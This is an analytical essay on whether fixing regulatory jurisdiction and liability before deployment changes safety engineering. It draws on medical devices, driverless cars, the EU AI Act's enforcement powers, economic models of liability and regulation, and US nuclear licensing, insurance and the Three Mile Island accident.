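# Does Settling Legal Authority Before Deployment Change How Safety Is Engineered?

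## What it means to settle legal authority first

Legal authority over a technology has two parts. Jurisdiction is the power of a particular agency, court or level of government to make and enforce rules about it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused by one's product or conduct. Lawmakers settled much of both for civil nuclear power before the industry grew. Other technologies spread first, and agencies and courts worked out their powers afterwards. Engineers who know beforehand who can stop them and who will pay for harm might design, test, record and release differently from engineers who find out later. But customers, insurers or the fear of a scandal might also push both groups to do much the same.

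Before a company can sell a new replacement heart valve in the United States, it needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for medicines and medical devices. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* explains that the company must submit laboratory and clinical evidence, which the agency must find sufficient. By contrast, CT scanners, which build cross-section images from X-rays, got some of their safety features after they were already in use. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose after reconfiguring a machine. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, by the economists Galasso and Luo, reports that the manufacturers' association then launched standards for dose displays, alerts when a dose passes a set threshold, and uniform dose-recording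 software.

The FDA had jurisdiction over the scanners all along, but it had no rule that made a scanner without an alert unlawful. It investigated for a year and concluded that the two makers, GE Healthcare and Toshiba, had broken none of its regulations. The courts cleared them too. Whether authority was settled is therefore really two questions, whether an agency had jurisdiction and whether it had a rule that prohibited the unsafe design.

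### The decisions inside legal authority

Somebody has to decide who may permit a product, which standard it must meet, who can order a halt, and who pays when it hurts someone. Lawmakers can answer these questions years apart.

Countries differ on who must judge a product before its first sale. Under premarket approval, as with the heart valve, a regulator gives permission based on evidence. Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle or aircraft design before anyone may sell or use units of it. In Britain, for example, a carmaker submits samples of a new model for independent testing. The approval authority must also check that the factory can keep producing cars that match the samples before it can issue an approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*.

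In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the safety rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, does not approve cars in advance but may check them afterwards. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency buys new cars from dealers and pays outside laboratories to test them, and a failed test can lead to an investigation and a recall. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin under its own certification. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A maker that cannot meet a rule may instead ask for an individual waiver, for which it usually has to provide evidence of safety. NHTSA granted one in February 2020 to Nuro,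 which makes small driverless vehicles.

A regulator can have full jurisdiction and still have no standard that fits the product. The federal car standard on electronic stability control specifies a test in which a machine makes precise movements of the steering wheel, so nobody can run it on a car without a steering wheel. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a maker could not validly certify a car that the agency had no means of testing. NHTSA (2020) reversed this position under the same statute, allowing a maker acting in good faith and with reasonable care to certify such a car on other grounds, such as simulation or engineering analysis.

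Regulators can also ask for a safety case instead of compliance with a detailed standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the operator of a driverless shuttle would argue from test results that its vehicle stops in time for pedestrians on a named route below a named speed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Developing Danger*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith sketched how permission could depend on a safety case. The developer publishes its argument, critics and competitors comment, the developer answers them, and the agency decides whether the case is reasonable. The permission lasts only as long as the developer does what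 it promised in the case.

The power to halt an AI system can take effect on a different date from the legal duties on its developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since August 2025. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the European Commission's AI Office could deal with these developers only informally for the first year. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and, in the extreme case, require a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

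Settling legal authority also includes settling who pays for harm. Under negligence, a person pays only for failing to take reasonable care. If blasting at a quarry cracks a neighbour's wall, the neighbour has to show that the quarry was careless. Under strict liability, the quarry pays for the wall however careful it was. American law also has preemption, under which federal law displaces state law, including state-law injury claims. If a federal rule lets carmakers choose between two kinds of seat restraint, and a court holds that the rule preempts state claims, a passenger cannot win damages by arguing that the maker should have chosen the other kind.

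An agency's approval does not by itself determine who is liable. Smith notes that the link between approval and liability could vary from state to state, and that a court might treat compliance with an approved safety case as evidence of reasonable conduct, and a departure from it as evidence, or even proof, of negligence. Lawmakers can also leave liability open while they settle other questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October 2026, two months after the AI Office gained its powers, that members of the European Parliament were still proposing liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act.

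The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its legal powers. It may now request a model's source code, but its AI safety unit had just over 40 people to assess such material, according to the official figure in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office as the powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.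 A small team can send requests, but judging whether the answers describe a safe model takes specialists, and a developer who doubts that the regulator has them may prepare for little beyond the paperwork.

### Four dates

To compare sectors, it helps to pin the order down to four dates for each.

| Date | What fixes it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | A statute or court ruling gives a named body binding power over the technology | Voluntary commitments, or a power that rival agencies or courts still dispute |
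| Safety standard usable | An engineer can check a real design against the standard and get an answer | A standard that presupposes a different design, like the steering-wheel test |
| Liability settled | A developer can tell in advance who pays for which kind of harm, and under which rule | A bill under debate, or a first lawsuit without a ruling |
| Large-scale deployment | The technology is in routine service outside trials, and people who never agreed to a test meet it in ordinary life | Prototypes, pilot schemes, or a first launch in one city |

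The last date, when deployment becomes large-scale, is the hardest to fix precisely. No single number of units works across sectors, since a dozen power reactors expose far more people than a dozen drones. Exposure is a better measure, though it usually gives a span of years rather than a day. The Cybercab's first day in Austin, for example, was a commercial deployment but not yet a large-scale one. Jurisdiction can also be hard to date. Where the power to permit and the power to halt took effect at different times, as parts of the AI Act did, the comparison should include both dates.

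### Where the law meets the engineering

Safety engineering means finding hazards, designing against them, testing, deciding whether to release the system, and monitoring it in use. The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), describes this work unusually explicitly.

The work begins with hazard analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong in the hardware, the software, the connections between them and the way people use them. They then assign each hazard a severity and a probability. "Catastrophic" covers a death or a loss of $10 million or more, and "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. A table gives the risk level for each combination. A catastrophic hazard is a serious risk if its probability is "remote" and a medium risk if it is "improbable". It drops out of the table only if engineers eliminate it.

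Engineers then use the analysis to set the requirements, meaning what the design must do or prevent. The standard ranks the possible remedies, starting with design choices that eliminate the hazard, followed by design changes that make an accident rarer or milder, devices that interrupt one in progress, warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. The ranking helps in judging how fundamental a safety change is. The dose alerts on CT scanners were warnings, which rank fairly low. But the major scanner makers also changed the design by reviving a method of building the image that had long been set aside. According to Brookings, this allowed doses up to 80–90 per cent lower in some applications. The method was slower, and its images looked less familiar to radiologists.

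Architecture is the division of work among a system's parts, including what happens when one fails. Under the standard, engineers assess software by how bad the outcome could be and how much control the software has, rather than by probability, because a new program has no failure history to count. A program that can kill before anyone has time to step in needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. A program that only informs an operator, who need not act on it to prevent an accident, needs less. Engineers then verify by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection that each remedy is in place and works, and they record the result in a hazard log open to both the contractor and the government.

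The law matters most directly at the next step, the release decision. Before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, "the appropriate authority" must accept the remaining risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever that authority is willing to accept, and a separate Defense Department instruction names the authority. The method therefore relies on someone outside engineering to decide what risk is acceptable. The FDA decides for the heart valve, and the manufacturer decides for an American car, with NHTSA checking later. Where no regulator has jurisdiction, whoever runs the company decides. Monitoring follows release, and if accident reports show that a risk is higher than people thought, the authority has to accept it again.

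Liability affects the same steps less directly. In *Technology Issues and Product Liability*, Morrow (1994) described the "defensive design" that lawsuits encourage, in which engineers analyze faults and worst cases and a team of specialists reviews every aspect of a design. Morrow complained that courts tell engineers to make safe products without telling them how safe. Engineers also normally write down the reasons for their decisions, and a plaintiff's lawyer may later read that record aloud in court. Stronger liability could therefore lead to more testing but less documentation.

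If early authority does change practice, it ought to leave traces that an outsider can look for:

- redundancy, such as a second brake circuit or cooling pump that takes over when the first fails;
- limits on use, which in automated driving go by the name of operational design domain: the roads, weather and speeds in which a system is designed to work;
- test evidence that someone outside the project could check;
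- logging detailed enough to reconstruct an accident;
- independent review of the hazard analysis, by people who do not answer for the schedule;
- a power to stop a release, held by a named person or body, and preferably some occasion on which they used it.

A company can write most of these into a manual at little expense. They count for more when following them requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a launch, redesigning a product or giving up a market.

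### Why comparing sectors can mislead

Even if sectors where legal authority was settled early turn out to have more redundancy, fuller logs and stricter reviews, the timing may not be the cause. Lawmakers may find it easier to act early when the hazard is already obvious, or when there are few enough firms for an agency to deal with each one. Either condition could lead to careful engineering without a statute.

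The CT scanner case suggests that a visible hazard and a handful of big firms can drive safety work by themselves. After the 2009 disclosures and the press coverage that followed, patent applications in radiation safety rose by over 100 per cent relative to other technologies in the same field, comparing 2010–15 with 2005–09. Firms that had no part in the accidents responded too. The regulator and the courts had just cleared the manufacturers, so a new finding of fault can hardly explain the increase. Galasso and Luo attribute it to greater awareness of the risk among the public and the medical profession. They also found that the largest producers responded fastest, and they argue that firms agree on safety standards more easily in a concentrated industry. If these conditions also lead to early legislation, anyone who simply compares sectors will mistake their effect for that of the legislation.

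The bias can also run the other way. Lawmakers may regulate early the technologies that are hardest to make safe, and these could still have worse accidents than a harmless product that nobody thought to regulate. Studying more sectors does not correct the bias in either direction if lawmakers chose all of them for the same reasons.

Better evidence comes from a rule that changed on a known date while the product stayed the same, or from documents that tie a specific design decision to a rule. Even then, manufacturers may respond differently to the same rule. NHTSA concluded that its 2016 letter to Google had imposed major design restrictions because it effectively required manufacturers to build cars that the agency could test under its own procedures. But after the letter, some manufacturers continued to certify vehicles that the agency could not test exactly as its procedures specified,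 while others felt unable to.

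## What economic models predict about the order

Two manufacturers may respond differently to the same rule because one has more to lose in court or knows more about its own product. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell used differences like these to compare liability with safety regulation. He gave four things to check before choosing between them: whether firms or the authority know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay in full for the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

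Under liability, a firm that knows its product is unusually dangerous expects to pay more in damages, so it has reason to take more care even if no regulator has examined the product. This incentive weakens if the firm is too poor to pay or if victims cannot trace the harm to it. A safety rule binds poor firms as much as rich ones, but it can only be as good as the regulator's knowledge. Shavell concluded that countries already combine the two approaches fairly sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulating serious hazards to health or the environment.

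*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a firm that spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm that faces only liability instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is everything the firm owns. If a chemical store could do $50 million of harm but owns only $10 million and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, it will plan as if an accident cost $5 million.

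The regulator in this model cannot see each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Safe firms then spend too much and dangerous ones too little. Shavell concludes that it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If *q* or *y* is very low, no firm goes beyond the standard and liability adds nothing. Regulation also does better where the regulator knows of a danger that the whole industry underestimates.

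Everyone in Shavell's comparison knows the rules before choosing how careful to be. The model can't predict anything about the order unless it also includes the cost of changing a product after its release.

### One sensor, four legal situations

In a toy example with invented numbers, a firm designing a machine could add a backup sensor for $2 million. The sensor would cut the expected harm from accidents by $3 million, so society would gain $1 million. But the firm counts only the harm it expects to pay for. It adds the sensor if $3 million multiplied by its chance of paying is more than $2 million, so the chance must be above two thirds.

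| When the law arrives, and what it does | Chance that the firm pays | What the sensor saves the firm | Cost of the sensor | Does the firm fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 0.5 | $1.5m | $2m | No |
| Before design, makes liability clear | 0.9 | $2.7m | $2m | Yes |
| After launch, makes liability clear | 0.9 | $2.7m | $8m (refit) | No |
| Before design, exempts the firm | 0 | $0 | $2m | No |

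The same law changes the design only if it comes early. Stiffer liability after launch would not help either, because even a firm certain to pay damages would have to spend $8 million to save $3 million, and forcing it to do so would leave society worse off. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) made the general point that adjusting to a new rule costs money, while the benefit is only what the rule adds to existing precautions. Lawmakers should therefore change rules less often than if they were starting afresh, and should sometimes let existing products stay as they are.

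As Shavell notes, that argument applies only when past behaviour is durable, as with a smoke scrubber that may last for years. This limit matters a good deal for software. If the firm in the toy example could add its backup through a $2 million software update, the late law would work as well as the early one, apart from the accidents in between. A late law can also influence the next model, which is still being designed.

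The date of the statute matters less than what engineers expect the law to be. A firm that thinks it will probably be liable by the time accidents happen will fit the sensor without waiting for parliament. Settling the law early does no good in itself, as the exemption in the last row shows. A regulator could still get the sensor into an exempt firm's machine by refusing permission to sell without it, but only if the regulator knew the sensor was worth having.

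### Too much care

Doubt about liability made the firm in the toy example less careful, but it can also make a firm too careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied a firm that must choose how much risk to impose on others before it knows how much a court will allow. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. It can reduce that risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters.

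Let *x* be the amount of risk, *L(x)* the expected harm, and *F(x)* the chance that a court finds that much risk unlawful. At the socially best level, *x\**, the railway's gain from adding a little more risk is

[1 − *F(x\*)*] *L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)* *L(x\*)*.

The railway will run more risk than it should if the result is positive, and will be more cautious than the fires justify if it is negative. The left-hand term comes from the chance that the railway never pays for the extra harm. The right-hand term comes from the higher chance of losing in court and having to pay for all the harm, not only the extra.

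The sensor example shows how much the second effect can matter. Suppose that expected harm is $10 million without the sensor and $7 million with it, and that the probability of a court holding the firm liable is 0.6 without the sensor and 0.3 with it. Fitting the sensor then cuts the firm's expected damages from $6 million to $2.1 million, so the firm would pay up to $3.9 million for a sensor that prevents $3 million of harm. If the probability stayed at 0.6 with the sensor, fitting it would save the firm only $1.8 million, and the firm would leave it out.

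The effect of legal uncertainty depends on how courts calculate damages. If a firm pays only for the additional harm caused by falling short of the standard, a narrow miss costs it almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty then leads only to too little care. Because the effect varies with the damages rule, there is no reason to expect every firm in an unsettled field to be reckless. Some will overspend on whatever they think will impress a judge, whether or not it prevents accidents. According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), more uncertainty also harms firms when enforcers go after the worst offenders first, which would give even a firm that dislikes regulation a reason to want the rule settled.

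### Three models of the launch decision

In Shavell's model, the firm chooses a level of care once. Three more recent models let a firm develop a product, decide when to launch it and learn about it. In all three, the firm knows the legal regime from the start, so none of them directly compares an early law with a late one. They compare settled laws with different contents, including one under which the regulator has to wait until the product is on sale.

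#### Driverless cars and who pays for crashes

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) models a single company that develops a driverless car while other firms sell conventional ones. The company starts with no safety knowledge and builds it up through investment. Each further improvement prevents fewer accidents than the last, and the knowledge decays unless the company keeps investing. The company also chooses its price and launch date. It is liable for a fixed share of the damage from every crash, regardless of fault.

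In the 2020 version of the paper, Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to the American car market, with 7.4 accident claims a year per 100 insured cars and about $39,000 of damage per damaged vehicle. A higher liability share for the company makes the car safer in the long run, but it delays the launch, and the company at first sells fewer cars at a higher price. An early improvement in safety therefore earns the company less, and the saving on liability outweighs this only after sales have grown. For the first eight years, the car is safest if the company pays nothing. The highest share at which the company still develops the car is 29 per cent, and it takes 20 years for that share to produce the safest car.

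Under a negligence rule, the company is fully liable if its car falls below a set safety level and not liable if the car meets it. The company then invests faster, because reaching the level removes all its liability at once. But a stricter level still delays the launch, and once the car has passed it, the company has no further legal incentive to make the car safer. For most of the levels tested, the car's long-run accident rate is the same as with no liability. A minimum safety standard that the car must meet before launch has much the same effects.

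The best negligence standard in the model allows more accidents than conventional cars have. By the paper's formula, it works out to about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars, compared with 7.4 for conventional cars and 12 for the company's car at launch with no liability. A stricter standard that delayed the launch until the car matched human drivers would speed up the early safety work further, but it would also block sales that already do more good than harm, because the first buyers value the car so highly.

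I would not lean on the 29 per cent, and neither should a legislator.

Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what safety research costs, and they chose a figure that guaranteed such a cut-off would exist. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. Even the direction may vary by industry, since economists have found that liability increases innovation in some places and reduces it in others.

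#### Testing before launch, learning after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm whose product may be good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. Before launch, the firm can pay for tests, whose results are public. After launch, evidence arrives for free, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. An ideal planner would use three cut-offs, giving up if confidence in the product falls too low during testing, launching once it is high enough, and withdrawing the product if later evidence lowers confidence too far. An unregulated firm would skip the tests, launch at once and never withdraw.

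The paper compares three ways of correcting this. Under liability, the firm pays for as long as a bad product stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority can order the product off the market. Under authorisation, the authority also decides when the product may go on sale, though the firm still decides how long to keep testing before giving up.

Liability and a withdrawal power can remove a bad product at the same point and still lead firms to do different work before launch. Liability takes more of the firm's profit, so the firm gives up on doubtful products sooner. Under a withdrawal power, the firm keeps its profit until it is ordered to withdraw the product. If testing is cheap, the firm launches later than it would under liability, because a product with more evidence is likely to stay on sale longer.

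The best mix of authorisation and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If the benefit is small, Henry and colleagues recommend using both, because liability discourages firms from testing poor prospects for too long. If it is large, they would drop liability and approve more readily, as several governments did when they promised legal indemnity to the makers of COVID-19 vaccines. They also describe aviation as a field with fairly lenient approval and a serious threat of liability, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which the American aviation regulator authorised after less than two years of tests. That example gives little support for the arrangement, since two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019.

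Without regulation, this firm behaves much worse than Dawid and Muehlheusser's carmaker, which invests in safety even if it has no liability. The difference comes from what each paper assumes about customers. In *Smart Products*, car buyers know the accident rate and pay less for a dangerous car. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, the firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, an assumption that suits cases where the evidence is too technical for customers to follow.

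#### A regulator who arrives after launch

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) comes closest to modeling the late-law situation. In its model, a firm divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its possible harms, so every dollar spent on investigation lowers the chance that the product will work. The regulator can act only after the product is on the market. It can then investigate, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof. It cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits.

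The main result is that any combination of fines, bans and budgets that leads the regulator to make the right decisions leaves the firm with no reason to investigate early. If expected harm is modest, the regulator should allow a product whose harm is unknown, so the firm gains nothing by investigating and is fined if it finds harm. If expected harm is large, the regulator should ban such a product, and the firm might want to investigate to escape the ban. But the regulator will investigate as much as it should only if fines take all the firm's profit, and then the firm gains nothing by escaping the ban.

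Lawmakers can get firms to investigate early if they accept worse regulation, by allowing bans without proof but keeping fines low enough that an honest firm still makes money. In the paper's numerical example, a product is worth 2 to society. With expected harm of 1.49, the firm would ideally spend 40 per cent of its budget on investigation, but under the best achievable rules it spends nothing, because the loss from worse regulation would outweigh the benefit of investigation. With expected harm of 1.65, the benefit outweighs the loss, and the firm spends 38 per cent. If expected harm is below what consumers gain from the product, no set of rules in the model makes the firm investigate.

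Figueroa and colleagues also consider a firm that can earn nothing until it has evidence about harm, roughly as under premarket approval. Such a firm investigates more than is socially ideal. Competition, by contrast, leads each firm to investigate less. In another example, a monopolist spends 47.5 per cent of its budget on investigation, while two rivals spend nothing on it if the one that puts more into development is fairly sure to win. If luck matters more, each rival spends about 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is higher than under monopoly.

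The model applies to products that are hard to modify once the harm is known, such as asbestos or lead paint. A firm that could repair its product cheaply would have more reason to look for faults. According to the paper, its results may not hold for technologies whose abilities appear suddenly as they grow, because the model may then allow several outcomes instead of one.

### The case for waiting

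The best-known argument against early law comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

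The case for waiting is that an early rule may require the wrong investment. Suppose lawmakers in the toy example had acted early but required a different $2 million part that turned out to prevent nothing. The firm would have wasted the money, and repealing the rule would not recover it. Shavell's point about durable investments applies to bad early rules as much as to good late ones. Even a sensible standard can outlast the design it was written for, as with the federal stability test that assumes a vehicle has a steering wheel.

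Lawmakers can decide which agency may stop a product, and who pays for harm, long before anyone can write a good technical standard. Liability is useful here because it leaves the firm, rather than the regulator, to predict the danger. Under negligence, however, a court must still decide what reasonable care was, so the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell describe remains. Strict liability avoids that question but leads to the delays in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, and neither rule does much about a harm that even the firm cannot foresee.

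Waiting also produces knowledge only if somebody has a reason to look. The firm in Figueroa and colleagues' model stays ignorant because it profits from not knowing, and the regulator would learn from years of use only about harms that are easy to notice. Collingridge's own answer was to prefer technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply later. In the toy example, that means spending a little at the design stage, perhaps on a mounting and a spare connection for the sensor, to reduce the $8 million cost of the refit to an amount a later law could justify.

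The dilemma is therefore a good argument against setting detailed standards early for long-lived hardware, but a much weaker one for leaving undecided who may order a halt.

### What the cases can test

The models disagree in places, but they give predictions that the history of real technologies could contradict:

- **Early law should show up in the parts that are expensive to change.** Late law should mostly produce warnings, training and software updates. Deep redesigns of existing products after a late law would count against this, unless the redesign was cheap.
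- **An early exemption should weaken voluntary safety work.** If firms with little liability still go well beyond what the regulator requires, something else is driving them, such as customers or the fear of losing an expensive plant.
- **Jurisdiction without a usable standard should split an industry.** Some firms should hold back or overspend while others press on, as carmakers did after NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google.
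- **Making producers pay regardless of fault should delay launches.** A negligence rule or a minimum standard should bring more safety work before launch, and less pressure to improve once the product has passed.
- **Premarket approval should produce more evidence of harm before release than a regulator who can act only afterwards.** Finding equally good evidence in both settings would be a serious problem for Figueroa and colleagues' model.
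- **The order should matter least where buyers can see the danger and bear it themselves.** It should matter most where the harm falls on strangers, or where customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

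## Nuclear power: licensing and liability fixed before the industry grew

Congress settled most of the legal authority over American nuclear power before the country had any commercial reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which could also inspect a plant or suspend its operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over these powers in 1975. Congress did not at first decide who would pay for a disaster. According to a history posted by the Department of Energy (2021), this uncertainty made private companies slower to enter the industry, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because those companies might otherwise have pulled out.

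| Date | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction settled | 1954 | Congress gave the AEC power to license, inspect and halt reactors |
| Liability settled | 1957, with major changes in 1966 and 1975 | The Price-Anderson Act fixed who pays and how much |
| Safety standard usable | 1962 to 1974, in pieces | The AEC issued rules on siting, then general design, then emergency cooling |
| Large-scale deployment | Early 1970s | The first plant supplied power in December 1957, but the boom in orders began in the mid-1960s, and about 20 reactors in 1970 became more than 50 by 1975 |

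The technical standards came later than the licensing and liability rules. For years the AEC judged reactors case by case, and by the time it completed its general design criteria in 1971, utilities had ordered dozens of plants.

### What a licence required of engineers

A company needed one permit to build a plant and another to operate it. For both, its engineers had to show that the plant could survive each accident on a list of "design-basis accidents". The best known is a complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Engineers must assume that outside electricity fails at the same time and that one backup component does not work. Since 1974 they have also had to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

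The broader principle is defence in depth, under which no single failure should release radiation. The tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water, and an airtight containment building surrounds them all. The AEC's 1962 siting rule had engineers assume a large release inside the containment. Even then, a person standing at the edge of the site for two hours had to receive no more than 25 rem, roughly 40 times what an average American now receives in a year.

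Containment is very hard to add to a finished plant, so early jurisdiction ought to matter most there. But even there, the AEC was partly catching up with manufacturers. In the mid-1960s they began selling much larger reactors, and AEC reviewers realised that a melting core might break through the containment. The reviewers demanded stronger emergency cooling, including for plants whose design was well advanced.

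The AEC also had the job of promoting nuclear power. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the agency, the electric utilities and the responsible congressional committee as allies with a shared interest in the status quo, until new civil society groups and politicians broke up the alliance in the 1970s. Cohen (1979) found that public participation in licensing also made plants considerably more expensive, and blamed the regulator's inability to settle how much risk society should accept. Congress had assigned that judgement to the regulator early on, but it was still hard to make.

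### Who pays after an accident

Suppose an accident at an American plant with one large reactor causes $20 billion of harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act determines who pays, in four steps.

First, the law channels claims to the operator. Victims can claim from the plant's operator even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, because the operator's cover extends to everyone who might be liable except the federal government. After a severe release, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences. A victim then has to prove only the injury or damage, its cost, and that the released radiation caused it (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Congress added this form of strict liability in 1966 because many states had none for nuclear accidents.

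Second, the operator's insurance pays. Operators of large reactors must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site.

Third, if the insurance runs out, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the remaining cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge. They pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year.

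Fourth, the total from insurance and the pool is capped at about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). In the example, victims would depend on Congress for the other $3.7 billion.

The original scheme relied much more on taxpayers. In 1957 private insurance covered $60 million, and the federal government promised to cover the next $500 million. Congress created the industry pool in 1975, at $5 million per reactor, and let it replace the government's share as the industry grew. That share reached zero for large reactors in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th such reactor.

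The pool is an effective way to raise money for victims, but it does little to punish a careless operator. In the $20 billion example, the plant that caused the accident owes the pool at most $166 million, less than 1 per cent of the harm, and a plant that had no part in it owes the same. Under the 1957 scheme, the operator would have owed nothing beyond its insurance. If liability were the only incentive, Shavell's model would predict that operators take far too little care.

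But the risk of losing the plant also gives operators a reason to avoid accidents. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the country's worst nuclear accident, cost about $973 million to clean up. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to Arceneaux and colleagues.

### What the insurers do

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, writes all the liability policies. There have been too few accidents to calculate premiums from past losses, so its underwriters use judgement. They consider the type of reactor, its containment and its operating record, but size and location usually affect the premium most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside, however well its staff run it.

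Premiums are modest, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers put about three quarters of each premium into a reserve and refund part of it ten years later. The refund depends on the losses of the whole industry, so a careful operator shares its reward with careless ones. In 2018 insurers returned $53 million, or 92 per cent of the reserve premiums from 2008.

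The insurers' engineers also inspect plants. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that they look for risks during design, construction and operation, and recommend ways to make losses rarer or smaller. Their inspections supplement the NRC's, and *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* says they concentrate on a plant's programmes and management. Operators therefore have another outside reviewer, though its stated purpose is to protect the insurers' money.

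### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling while water was escaping through the valve, and about half the core melted.

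The containment at Three Mile Island held, and the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. This is the best evidence that licensing had been worthwhile. But the President's Commission on the accident found that poor training had left the operators unprepared, and that their mistakes had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

Regulators and engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak that confused the operators. A government-sponsored study had found in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks. It used probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers start from a fault, trace each way the backups could fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path. As a hypothetical example, if a valve sticks open once in ten years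 at each reactor and the crew misreads it once in a hundred times, each reactor would suffer a damaged core about once in 1,000 years. Across 70 reactors, that is about once in 14 years. The method was still controversial, and the NRC had publicly distanced itself from the study's summary two months before the accident.

The industry had also received a more direct warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island.

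After the accident the NRC required better training on simulators, an engineering adviser on each shift, a review of every control room and a direct indicator of whether relief valves were open. In 1988 it asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic risk assessment to do so. Most of these changes involved people, procedures and instruments, as one would expect for plants whose structures were already in place.

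The industry itself founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant and reports the results privately. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to harsh private criticism and the active involvement of chief executives.

### Why the companies began to inspect each other

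The Price-Anderson insurance pool seems an obvious reason for nuclear operators to have set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, argues that they did so because they realised after Three Mile Island that Price-Anderson had made them each other's insurers.

The dates and amounts don't fit this very well. The master policy for the pool, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, took effect in August 1977, and the companies did not create a common inspectorate in the 19 months before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident never triggered the pool, because the plant's own insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about half of that. The most any other owner could have owed was $5 million per reactor.

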